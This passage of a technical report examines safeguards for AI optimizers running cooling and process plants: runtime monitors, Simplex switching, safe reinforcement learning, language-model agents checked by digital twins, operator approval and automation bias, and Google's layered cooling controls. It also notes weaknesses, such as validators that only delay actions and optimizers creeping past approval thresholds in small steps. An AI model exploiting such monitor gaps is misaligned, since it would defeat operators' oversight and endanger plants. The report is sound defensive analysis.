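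The monitor has to take control from the optimizer before the water reaches the temperature limit. Suppose another chiller is available but takes 15 minutes to start, and the monitor runs every five minutes, so up to 20 minutes may pass before the chiller is running. If the plant is 40 tons short, the water warms by about 1°F in that time, and the monitor has to switch at 47°F. If it is 100 tons short, the water warms by 2.4°F, and the monitor has to switch at 45.6°F. A single fixed threshold would have to be set for the worst shortage, so it would take control from the optimizer needlessly on most other days.

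Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this waste in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by calculating in advance which states each trusted controller can recover from under different conditions. The monitor then uses the result that fits the present conditions, and can also choose between several trusted controllers. On a small mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

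Researchers disagree about whether switching controllers or using barrier-function filters gives smoother operation. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that switching can make a system jump back and forth when the main controller keeps pushing it toward a limit, and they say barrier-function filters make smoother corrections. Jäger and colleagues instead attribute the jumping to those filters, whose limits can turn on and off repeatedly near the edge of the safe region. Both problems seem real. A Simplex plant can reduce the jumping caused by switching by waiting until the water cools well below the switching temperature, perhaps to 45°F, before the optimizer takes over again.

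### What the guarantees assume

These designs have mathematical proofs, but each proof holds only under conditions that a plant may not meet. Most also require the plant to be in a safe state when the check first takes over.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the chiller plant | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good enough | A dirty chiller delivers 450 tons instead of 500 | Compare past predictions with what happened |
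| Disturbances stay within a known bound | The load rises by 90 tons an hour when the bound is 60 | Set the bound from the steepest rise on record, plus a margin |
| The starting state is fresh and correct | The model starts at 44°F when the water is already at 45.5°F | Use on-site readings, and refuse if they are too old |
| An acceptable correction exists and the software finds it in time | No permitted setting meets the temperature and humidity limits together | Decide in advance what happens when the search fails |
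| Fallback control works | The standby chiller doesn't start | Start it regularly as a test |

A small model error can matter a lot. With the dirty chiller, the water in the earlier example reaches 48°F at about 2:57 instead of 3:42. The plant could detect the error by storing each prediction and comparing it with later readings. If the model predicted 45.0°F for 3:00 and the water is at 48.2°F, the local system should stop relying on the model until someone finds the cause. A shared faulty sensor, described in the previous section, can defeat this comparison too.

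Jäger and colleagues point out that a filter's guarantee no longer holds if its search finds no solution or finishes too late. Delay is less of a problem in a chiller plant, which has minutes for the search, than in a robot, which has milliseconds. The plant's search is more likely to find no solution than to finish late, because limits can conflict however slowly a plant responds.

### Safety against needless intervention

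Every allowance for error makes the check reject or change more recommendations that were sound. If the load usually rises by 45 tons an hour but occasionally by 60, a check that always uses 60 will reject the chiller stop every time, keeping a second chiller running unnecessarily on most afternoons. A check that uses 45 will allow the stop, but the water will exceed 48°F on the occasional afternoon when the load rises by 60.

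The plant can make this choice separately for each limit. It should use the cautious assumption for limits that protect the chiller. For a comfort limit, an hour of slightly warm water may be better than forgoing savings all summer by rejecting setpoints.

The choice takes a different form in each design. Lowering s in a barrier function makes it intervene earlier and more gently. In a Simplex system, a larger estimate of the states from which the trusted controller can recover the plant delays the switch to that controller. The sampling filter is less likely to intervene needlessly when it tries more sequences. If 5% of the possible sequences are safe, it misses all of them about 0.6% of the time with 100 random tries and 36% of the time with 20. Each time this happens, it overrides a request that had a safe continuation.

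### Correcting a learned cooling controller

No experiment described below placed a predictive check between an off-site optimizer and a full-size plant. The experiment most similar to this report's chiller plant took place entirely in simulation.

In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) simulated a computer room with a temperature limit of 32°C. A controller that learned by trial and error chose the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes. When its only protection was a penalty for overheating, it exceeded the limit more than a thousand times in 50 days in some runs, sometimes by more than 15°C. Lowering the target temperature did not solve the problem.

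Their system, Safari, first trains the controller to imitate a conventional one. It then corrects each action to the nearest one predicted to keep the room temperature within the limit. It looks only one 15-minute period ahead and sets no condition on the final state. This probably matters less in a room where fans can speed up within minutes than in a plant with a locked-out chiller.

The quality of the correction depends on the model behind it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) used a linear model, which makes the nearest action easy to calculate, but trained it on the results of purely random actions, which a working plant could hardly allow. Safari's model comes from the room's energy balance, with one unknown constant that the team fitted to ordinary operating data. One version assumes that the room's temperature has settled by the end of the period. A second, Safari-2,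 calculates how the temperature changes during the period, and its average prediction error was below 0.9°C. A general-purpose neural network had an error below 0.5°C, but only if its training data included random actions that overheated the room. When trained on safe data alone, it predicted unsafe states badly.

The team compared the methods over 50 simulated days of learning. The last column gives the size that a quarter of the violations exceeded.

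| Protection | Violations | Upper-quartile size |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Hundreds | 14.5°C |
| Maximum cooling after a violation | Hundreds | 7.6°C |
| Nearest action, linear model | Hundreds | 2.3°C |
| Nearest action, settled-room model | Hundreds | 1.48°C |
| Nearest action, Safari-2 | 5 | 0.81°C |

The linear filter allowed about as many violations as the penalty did, but they were much smaller, so a filter with a rough model may still prevent the worst outcomes. The second row is Wang and colleagues' version of Simplex, which is weak because it switched to full cooling only after the room had overheated. A monitor that switched before the room overheated, as Simplex is designed to do, should do better.

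Another test measured the downside of caution. The team used six days of computing load from a real data centre with 4,000 servers, in which the heat could change every minute. A version called Safari-3 assumed that the load would climb as steeply as it ever had in the first four days. The team ran the test repeatedly on the other two days.

| Control | Average power | Violations | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
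| Conventional | 110.7 kW | Not given | Not given |
| Learned, penalty only | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.46°C |
| Learned, Safari-2 | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.65°C |
| Learned, Safari-3 | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.34°C |

Compared with Safari-2, the cautious assumption used about 1% more power and cut violations by more than half, to 18. Some of Safari-2's violations may occur because it compares the limit with the average temperature over the period, which is lower than the final temperature while the room is warming. Wang and colleagues say that random variation makes it difficult to guarantee zero violations, and they suggest a standby cooling unit as a last defence.

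These results are probably better than a real room would give, because the simulator calculated room temperature from the same kind of energy balance that Safari used to predict it, so Safari's model already had the right form. The team also tried a more detailed simulation of airflow around 299 servers, in which temperature varied from place to place. It was too slow to run for every decision, so they built a simplified model from its output. The better of two versions kept the temperature difference between the hot and cold sides almost entirely within its 20°C limit and saved about 14% of total power. This result is probably optimistic too, because the check's model came from the same simulation that stood in for the room.

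Running such a check on site takes little computing power. Safari-2 needed at most 0.2 seconds of each 15-minute cycle to find a correction. Obtaining a model that fits the particular building is harder. Zhang, Mahbod and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Physics and Post-Posed Shielding for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Method*, name two barriers to learned control of computer-room cooling: the amount of data it requires and the need for safety.

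### Language-model agents and a digital twin

Several recent systems use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to propose control actions and test them on a digital twin before applying them. An early version, *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024), had one language-model agent propose an action, another judge it and a third rewrite the instructions after a rejection. A digital twin does not necessarily predict the effect of an action, however. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the twin passes events to the agents and commands back to the equipment, which does not require prediction.

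*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes the full procedure. The language model proposes an action, a digital twin simulates it, and a validator compares the result with the limits. If the action fails this check, the model receives the reasons and tries again. After a set number of failures, control passes to a conservative fallback or a human operator.

They tested part of this on a laboratory rig with two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. The agents had to hold the average temperature steady. One validator checked whether a proposal would bring the temperature closer to its target, and another checked that each heater's power lay between 0 and 0.3 watts. In this experiment, though, the system had no fallback when the attempts ran out, so it applied the best action found so far, whether or not the validators had approved it. If a plant copied this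 arrangement, its validators could delay a bad action but not block it.

On the physical rig, each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running during that time, so the temperatures no longer matched those the model was using, which led to more retries and longer delays. The agents' average error was about a third larger than a standard controller's. On a simulated copy of the rig, which paused during each decision, decisions took 12 seconds on average, but the error was three times the standard controller's.

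The experiment also shows why the prediction should come from a simulator. When Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's own forecast with the correct solution, the forecast was off by 0.1°C after 3 seconds and by 3.3°C after 30. The model left out heat loss in one calculation and covered the whole interval in a single step in another. The researchers used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. A more lasting problem is that the validators were also language-model agents, so in the runs that used OpenAI's cloud service, the check probably depended on the same outside service as the proposal.

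*From Detection to Action* (2026) extends the retry loop. The twin simulates the proposed actions with the current fault included, and the validator reports which kind of rule an action broke, such as a limit, a precondition, a maximum recovery time or a rate limit, so that the next attempt can correct the violation.

Retries also make it more likely that the twin will approve a harmful action. Suppose the twin approves 5% of harmful actions and the language model proposes five in a row. If the twin's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A plant should therefore limit retries and treat repeated rejections as a sign that something is wrong with the proposals.

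The broadest comparison of checks comes from Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*. They simulated a chemical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor and then separates the liquids in a distillation column. It had eight control loops, 22 alarms, spare pumps and 11 automatic safety functions, which the agents could not bypass. Four language models each faced 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as a failed pump. The researchers ran every model with five levels of checking:

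- no check beyond whether the plant could carry out the command;
- another language model acting as judge;
- a simulation on the digital twin;
- fixed rules that test whether the evidence supports the action, whether the agent has authority to take it, and whether it follows procedures and limits;
- the same rules plus a prediction of the consequences.

Without any agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With checked actions, three of the language models cut the stops to between 5 and 8 and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without a check, 7 with the fixed rules and 15 with a language model as judge. The two extra stops with the judge could be chance, but the judge clearly did not make up for the model's weakness, whereas the fixed rules helped a great deal without predicting anything.

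The twin in this study used the same equations as the simulated plant, so its predictions were as accurate as possible. A real twin would match its plant less closely, so it would approve some actions that end in a stop and refuse some that would have prevented one. The study also ran only in simulation, so it did not test a link between an outside service and a plant.

In four of the scenarios, no check could have helped much. The distillation column's condenser, which turns vapour back into liquid, lost cooling. Vapour built up faster than the condenser could remove it, and the pressure rose until a safety function stopped the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz tested the single actions available to the agents and found none that led to recovery. Even a validator that correctly rejected all of them would not have prevented the shutdown.

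## Confirmation by an operator

After the automatic checks, a plant can require an operator to confirm a recommendation before it takes effect. Operators may know things that no sensor measures, but they will also approve some bad recommendations and refuse some sound ones. How often they make these errors depends on what the plant asks them to decide, how often it asks, and what it shows them on the screen.

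### Approval, thresholds and vetoes

The most cautious arrangement requires an operator to approve every change. If a recommendation arrives every five minutes, operators must make 288 decisions a day, or 96 in an eight-hour shift, each involving up to twelve values. The decisions take 2.4 hours a day at 30 seconds each, or 9.6 hours at two minutes each, which is still quick for judging twelve related values. Google's data-centre operators complained about this kind of work when they had to carry out an optimizer's recommendations themselves.

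A plant can instead require approval only when a change is large or hard to reverse. Stopping a chiller might always need approval, while a change of up to 2°F in the chilled-water setpoint would not. The plant should measure the change from the last value the operator approved, so that an optimizer can't get past the threshold in small steps. If the operator last approved 44°F, the setpoint can then rise to 46°F at most without new approval.

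A threshold would also catch the wrong-unit condenser flow from the first section, which passes the range limit, because the drop is large enough to require the operator's approval. The threshold can't catch a setpoint that becomes wrong without changing. If an optimizer gets stuck at 50°F on a dry morning, the setpoint is still 50°F when the air turns humid, and the operator isn't asked to approve it because it hasn't changed.

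With a veto, the recommendation takes effect after a set time unless the operator objects. With an override, the operator replaces a setpoint that is already in use, for example through the BACnet slot for manual commands. Approval and veto differ most when the operator doesn't answer, perhaps because they are on the roof dealing with a broken tower fan. The old setpoint then stays in force if approval is required, but the new one takes effect under a veto. A veto therefore suits changes that would do little harm if left in place for an hour, and approval is better for the chiller stop.

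Approval requests also have to expire. An operator who comes back at 2:12 and approves a recommendation from 2:00 is approving one that the optimizer has already replaced twice. The plant should withdraw each request when a newer one arrives. It should also repeat its checks on the plant's state at the moment of approval, because a pump can fail while the operator is reading.

### What the operator needs to see

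The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, specifies that an automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. It should also report its own failures and allow a manual override. Control room operators need the same information, and they also need to know how much time they have left to decide. For the chiller stop in the previous section, the screen might show the following.

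| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Present and proposed state | Two chillers running; stop one now |
| Reason | The load is 480 tons, and one chiller can supply 500 |
| Predicted effect | Water at 47.9°F by 4:00 if the load rises by 45 tons an hour, or 50.0°F if it rises by 60 |
| Nearest limit | 48°F |
| Commitment | The stopped chiller cannot restart before 4:00 |
| Age of the readings | 2 minutes |
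| Time left | 3 minutes, after which both chillers keep running |

The operator can use what she knows to judge which of the two forecasts is more likely. If she knows that a conference for 400 people starts at three, she has good reason to expect the steeper rise and refuse the setpoint. She would be more likely to approve it if the screen showed only "47.9°F, within limits". When the plant has clamped a value, the screen should also show the original request so that she can spot an obvious mistake.

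*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI advice, but had the opposite effect when checking the advice was easy compared with solving the problem alone. The reason in the table is easy to check because the operator can compare both numbers with the meters, whereas "The model is 94% confident" gives her nothing to compare. CISA advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output, but leaves open whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants.

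*Trusting the Tool* reports that people also rely less on advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Operators would not accept doing this 288 times a day, but for a chiller stop, the screen could show the recommendation only after the operator has entered how many chillers they would run for the next two hours.

The effect of a deadline is harder to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites earlier work in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and other work in which it made them depend less.

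### Experiments with an aid that is sometimes wrong

The most relevant experiments use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions in range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. The operator then has to find the cause, order a repair and control the affected part by hand during the minute the repair takes. An automated aid suggests the cause. Each reading needed to check the suggestion appears only after a mouse click and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers can record which readings each operator looked at.

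Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave this task to 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second group's aid gave only a diagnosis, and the third group's aid also listed what to do. The fourth group's aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed, which is the arrangement most like an operator approving setpoints. The experimenters told everyone with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row before giving a wrong one.

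Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. There were six, seven and five of these students in the three groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of those 18 students, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. A plant's log of which screens an operator opened is therefore poor evidence that the operator checked anything.

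The aid still reduced the total number of mistakes. Students without it diagnosed about 91% of ordinary faults correctly on the first attempt, so each made about 1.7 wrong diagnoses over all 19 faults, compared with about 0.4 for students with the aid. But the remaining mistakes were on a fault that nearly everyone diagnosed correctly without the aid. An operator's skill at running a plant by hand may therefore be a poor guide to how many bad recommendations that operator would catch.

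*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a much higher rate with an earlier version of the simulation, in which 74% of 23 students followed a false diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the relevant readings. On the test's first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, the students who later followed the false diagnosis had viewed about half of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for those who caught it.

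A veto might make people more careful than a request for approval. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one aid acted by itself unless the person vetoed it. People with that aid spent more time checking, and coped better when the aid failed completely, than people whose aid only gave recommendations. However, the veto came with a fixed waiting period, which may explain the extra checking. In the 2012 experiment, students could confirm as soon as they liked. Those whose aid did the whole repair took about 21 seconds to settle on a diagnosis, and the other aided groups took about 28. If having more time leads people to check more, a plant could keep the approval button inactive for the first half minute.

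### The effect of having seen the aid fail

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues tested whether an earlier failure makes people more careful. Every student had the aid that carried out the repair after confirmation, and every session ended with a false diagnosis. Half of the students had also seen a false diagnosis at the start. Two of those 44 followed the final one, compared with nine of the 44 who had only seen the aid succeed. (A conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), *Misuse of automation*, reports on the same 88 students, so it does not count as a second confirmation.)

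Among students who had seen an early failure, trust ratings for the aid fell sharply and then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but these students did not check less as their trust returned. They viewed about 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for the other students.

The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to the last diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who followed the false diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it had been much too low.

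Experiencing one kind of failure seems to prepare people only for that kind. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half of the students saw the aid miss two out of ten faults during training, and the rest only heard that it might fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the first group also overlooked it, compared with 80% of the second. But both groups followed the aid's false diagnosis at the end about equally often. A drill in which the optimizer stops sending setpoints may therefore leave operators unprepared for a plausible but wrong setpoint, so a plant should rehearse both failures.

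### From students to control rooms

The participants were students who used the aid for a few hours, whereas an operator may work with an optimizer for years. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, and researchers disagree about how much of it to expect from professionals.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research and found the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The second AutoCAMS experiment is consistent with this conclusion, since the early failure greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

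*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. Among the studies it covers, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, and three other studies of that kind found only weak signs of the bias. Many of the rest used paid online workers who had no stake in their judgements. Chiller operators have a stake, because they take the complaints when the building gets warm, so they would probably do better than the students. However, a good optimizer is wrong much less often than once in 19 times, so an operator has fewer chances to see it fail.

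The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A screen that accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a typed explanation for a refusal would discourage operators from refusing wrong recommendations.

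Most recent control-room studies have not measured how often operators catch bad advice. To do so, researchers have to include some bad advice on purpose, as the AutoCAMS teams did. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) instead compared people running a simulated formaldehyde plant with and without an AI panel, which gave the cause of a predicted failure and the steps to take. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) looked at whether operators' behaviour can predict a correct response to an alarm.

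### Why an acceptance rate is not a detection rate

A plant can easily count how often its operators accept recommendations, and a vendor may quote a high acceptance rate as a sign of quality. The rate alone is weak evidence of that. Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad, and each refuses 30. Both have an acceptance rate of 97%, even if one refused all 20 bad recommendations and the other refused none of them.

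| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations refused | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Sound recommendations refused | 12 of 980 | 28 of 980 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |

A rise in the acceptance rate could mean that the optimizer has improved or that the operators have stopped checking the recommendations. Recommendations that expire without an answer need their own category, because they look like acceptances under a veto rule and refusals under an approval rule.

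Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which recommendations were bad. For accepted recommendations, an engineer can check afterwards whether the water got too warm. Refused ones never took effect, so an engineer has to simulate them or ask the operator for the reason. The reasons can also show what information the automatic checks lack. If operators keep refusing a second cooling tower because its fan is under repair, adding the fan's maintenance status to the checks would make it unnecessary to ask them.

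A more direct method is to slip known bad recommendations in among the real ones and keep them from reaching the equipment whatever the operator decides. A precise estimate takes many trials. If an operator catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%.

### What a person adds and what confirmation costs

An operator on site may hear a pump bearing grinding, smell hot insulation near a motor, or know that a contractor is going to close a valve at three. None of this information reaches the optimizer or the automatic checks. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against their own senses and separate vibration, temperature and voltage readings. An operator can also object to something that nobody thought to write a rule for, as one reportedly did in 2021 when a chemical setpoint jumped at a waterworks in Oldsmar,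 Florida.

This advantage depends on where the operator is. Someone who supervises ten buildings from one desk cannot hear the bearings. If that person judges a request by the same drifting thermometer that the optimizer used, the confirmation adds little to the automatic checks.

Approvals take hours of work, and operators may also become less careful about checking. Each correct recommendation slightly encourages them to skip the next check, and nearly all of a reliable optimizer's recommendations are correct. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, students gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential. They kept checking most of the essential ones, but students whose aid did the whole repair tended to skip the extra steps needed to confirm the most complicated faults.

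Operators can also lose practice. At the end of that experiment, all the students had to manage without the aid. Those who had carried out the repairs themselves, with only advice from the aid, kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the start. Those who had only confirmed did slightly worse than at the start, although they could still diagnose faults. Manzey and colleagues say that a few hours in a laboratory may understate this effect. CISA lists maintaining skills as a benefit of keeping people involved in decisions, but pressing a confirm button is probably too little involvement to maintain them. It would help more if operators chose the setpoints themselves for a day every few weeks.

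### The December 2025 guidance and the EU AI Act

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies distinguish passive AI systems, which only advise, from active ones, which directly influence control. They suggest handling the advice of passive systems through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the chiller plant, an optimizer with direct control can make twelve rounds of changes in an hour before an operator who is busy elsewhere notices that an override is needed.

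The agencies therefore advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI does update the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. This is closer to requiring approval beyond a threshold than to requiring it for everything. The announcement by the US National Security Agency, one of the partners, lists human involvement in "critical decisions" among the main precautions (NSA, 2025). The agencies also call for logs that record the AI under its own identity, separate from any user or machine. Such logs let an investigator tell whether the optimizer or the operator chose a setpoint.

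The guidance is voluntary and applies mainly to machine learning and language models, though the agencies say it may also suit systems based on ordinary statistics or fixed logic. They are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, which includes being able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system. The system's design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

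An optimizer that lowers the power bill of an office building's chillers probably falls outside that category. One that sets chlorine doses at a waterworks might fall inside it, since a malfunction could endanger people, but that depends on whether the optimizer counts as a safety component when separate equipment also limits the dose. Under the Act, these duties were originally to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them.

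## The checks on Google's cooling controllers

The cooling systems in Google's data centres are the best-documented case of several checks working together. At first, operators applied an optimizer's recommendations by hand. By 2018, a cloud service was sending the recommendations directly to the plant, with checks both in the cloud and at the plant. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later adapted the design for the two trials with Trane.

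### Recommendations applied by hand

Google's early software for data-centre efficiency only gave advice. In Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*, Google's Joe Kava said that people still had to make the judgements and that he wanted engineers to review the recommendations.

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe a more capable version. One group of neural networks (models that learn patterns from data) predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Two more groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommendations would not break operating limits. All three groups apparently learned from the same sensor records, so the check was not independent of the optimizer's sensors.

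In a test at a working data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Evans and Gao also report a 15% cut in overhead, which is the part of power usage effectiveness (PUE) above 1. PUE is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.12, for example, cutting the overhead of 0.12 by 15% gives a PUE of about 1.10. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports the result as a 15% improvement in PUE itself, which would bring 1.12 down to 0.95. PUE cannot fall below 1, because the building's total includes the energy its computers use.

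The operators learned useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. A Google employee quoted in MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* said that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. Automation also removed a check, because a person no longer handled every recommendation before it took effect.

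### Direct control from the cloud

Gamble and Gao describe the system that replaced the manual work. Like the optimizer in the Trane trials, a cloud service chooses new settings every five minutes, using readings from thousands of sensors. It checks them against limits set by the data centre's operators and sends them to the plant. The local control system then checks the settings against its own limits before applying them. This two-layer verification is one of eight published protections.

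| Protection | When it acts |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Before sending, to drop actions with low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Before sending, and again on arrival |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Throughout |
| Monitoring for broken limits | While the optimizer is in control |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | After a limit is broken |
| Smooth transfer | During the switch |
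| The plant's own rules as backup | After the optimizer loses control |
| Human override | At any time |

Only uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification test a recommendation before it takes effect, and only the second layer of verification happens on site. Most of the other protections limit how long a bad setpoint stays in effect.

Gamble and Gao don't explain how the service calculates its confidence, but Luo and colleagues describe a similar method in the Trane trials. They trained ten networks on the same data, each with different random starting values, and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. The software adds the standard deviation of the networks' predictions to their average and drops the action if the sum exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit on the water temperature is 45°F and the predictions average 44.6°F, a standard deviation of 0.2°F gives 44.8°F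 and the software keeps the action, but a standard deviation of 0.7°F gives 45.3°F and the software drops it. The method works best in conditions that the networks have rarely encountered. It gives little protection against a faulty sensor, because all ten networks learn from the same data.

Google also kept the optimizer within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. Even so, Gamble and Gao report that the reduction in power used per ton of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. A plant that had used 0.60 kilowatts per ton before would have used about 0.53 at launch and 0.42 nine months later.

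The announcement attributes the growth in savings to more data, as the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to over 80 million. But the 30% figure compares the plants with their own past performance, and the announcement doesn't mention adjusting for weather or other changes at the sites. It is therefore weaker evidence than the savings in the Trane trials, which alternated between the two kinds of control. Google also planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured, but the announcement doesn't estimate how much more energy the plants used because of the narrow range.

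One anecdote from that year suggests that operators asked to approve every setting might well refuse good ones if they had only a few minutes to decide. During a tornado watch in the Midwest, the optimizer chose settings that the operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), a short summary of another outlet's report. Closer scrutiny showed that the settings were right for saving energy in those conditions.

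### The local checks in Google's patent

The 2018 announcement doesn't list the tests that the local control system ran. Gao, Gamble and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities*, a patent application that goes back to a filing in April 2017, give more detail. The inventors include Dan Fuenffinger, an operator who worked with the system. The application sets out ways to build a local controller and doesn't establish which of them Google used at any site. The controller may test:

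- whether each setting is within its permitted range;
- whether the recent recommendations for a setting have changed too fast;
- whether they have varied too much;
- whether any sensor reading is outside its normal range;
- whether the optimizer has been silent for too long, which the controller can detect from a regular "heartbeat" signal.

The controller also returns to the plant's own rules if equipment fails or if it loses contact with other controllers.

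The controller can apply the range test to the result of a request as well as to the number in it. In the application's example, a plant may run at most ten cooling towers, and ten are already on. The optimizer requests one more, and the controller calculates that this would make eleven and rejects the request.

The variance test is meant to catch an optimizer that has become unstable. Suppose its last six recommendations alternate between 45 and 47°F. Each is within the range, and a plant that allows changes of up to 3°F accepts every one. Their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1, while a steady setpoint has a variance of 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch the fault. But three recommendations of 45°F followed by three of 47°F also have a variance of 1, and that sequence could be a sound response to a change in the weather. A plant could separate the two cases by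 counting how often the setpoint reverses direction.

The patent office granted a version of this application on 7 November 2023, according to Patent Leaderboard. In the granted claims of *Integrating machine learning into control systems for industrial facilities*, the local system accepts one set of settings, refuses another because it "will result in unstable conditions", and then switches to the plant's own rules. But none of the tests in the claims predicts a setting's effects, and the networks that predict broken limits are part of the remote optimizer. A local controller with only the listed tests would reject a chilled-water setting of 35°F, but it could accept 50°F on a humid afternoon or a chiller shutdown that causes trouble an hour later.

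If even one setting is outside its range, the controller rejects the whole set, holds the last good values and switches the plant to the controller's own rules. This avoids a mismatched set of setpoints, but even a rounding error could interrupt the savings until the optimizer is back in control.

### Two layers in the Trane trials

The Trane trials took place at a university, where one chiller plant cooled several buildings, and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The optimizer controlled several chillers at once, so it needed many more limits than the optimizer in Google's data centres. Cooling demand was also less steady than in the data centres.

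Luo and colleagues, together with the Trane engineers and the facility managers, wrote 59 limits on the optimizer's actions and 24 on measurements such as temperatures. All 83 were part of the remote optimizer. The building management system (BMS) had separate safety checks.

| | Remote optimizer | BMS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on setpoints and equipment | 59 | Not published |
| Limits on measurements | 24, tested by prediction | Not published |
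| Response to a bad action | Drops it and considers others | Can change it before it reaches the equipment |

Even with only four values for each continuous setting, the twelve settings allowed about 10 million combinations, which the 59 action limits cut to roughly 100,000. For each remaining combination, the networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 limited measurements over the next 15 minutes. The optimizer dropped any combination whose prediction, plus the allowance for uncertainty, broke a limit. The limits ranged from a 45°F ceiling on a temperature to the nested, weather-dependent bound described earlier.

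Only the 59 action limits were certain to hold. The facility managers tolerated small, occasional breaches of the other 24 limits, but the developers found it very hard to get them to quantify how bad a breach was. When the predictions were not enough to prevent breaches, the developers made manual corrections.

The trials' mathematical formulation treats the BMS as part of the environment the optimizer acts on, along with the chillers and the weather. If the training data contain only the original requests, the optimizer therefore learns the effects those requests have after the BMS alters them. For example, if the BMS always lowers a request for 52°F to 50°F, the optimizer's predictions for 52°F will be accurate until an engineer raises the BMS limit.

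### Switching the optimizer on and off

By default, the plant ran on its own rules, the Sequence of Operations. When the optimizer was ready, it began to send recommendations, but they had no effect until the BMS operator flipped a switch. People could therefore look at some recommendations before any reached the equipment.

An automatic process returned control to the rules if the optimizer broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no action because of a software bug or conflicting limits. The developers or Trane could also remove the optimizer by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual removal, Trane had to flip the switch again before the optimizer could resume. Luo and colleagues don't make clear whether Trane also had to do this after an automatic removal.

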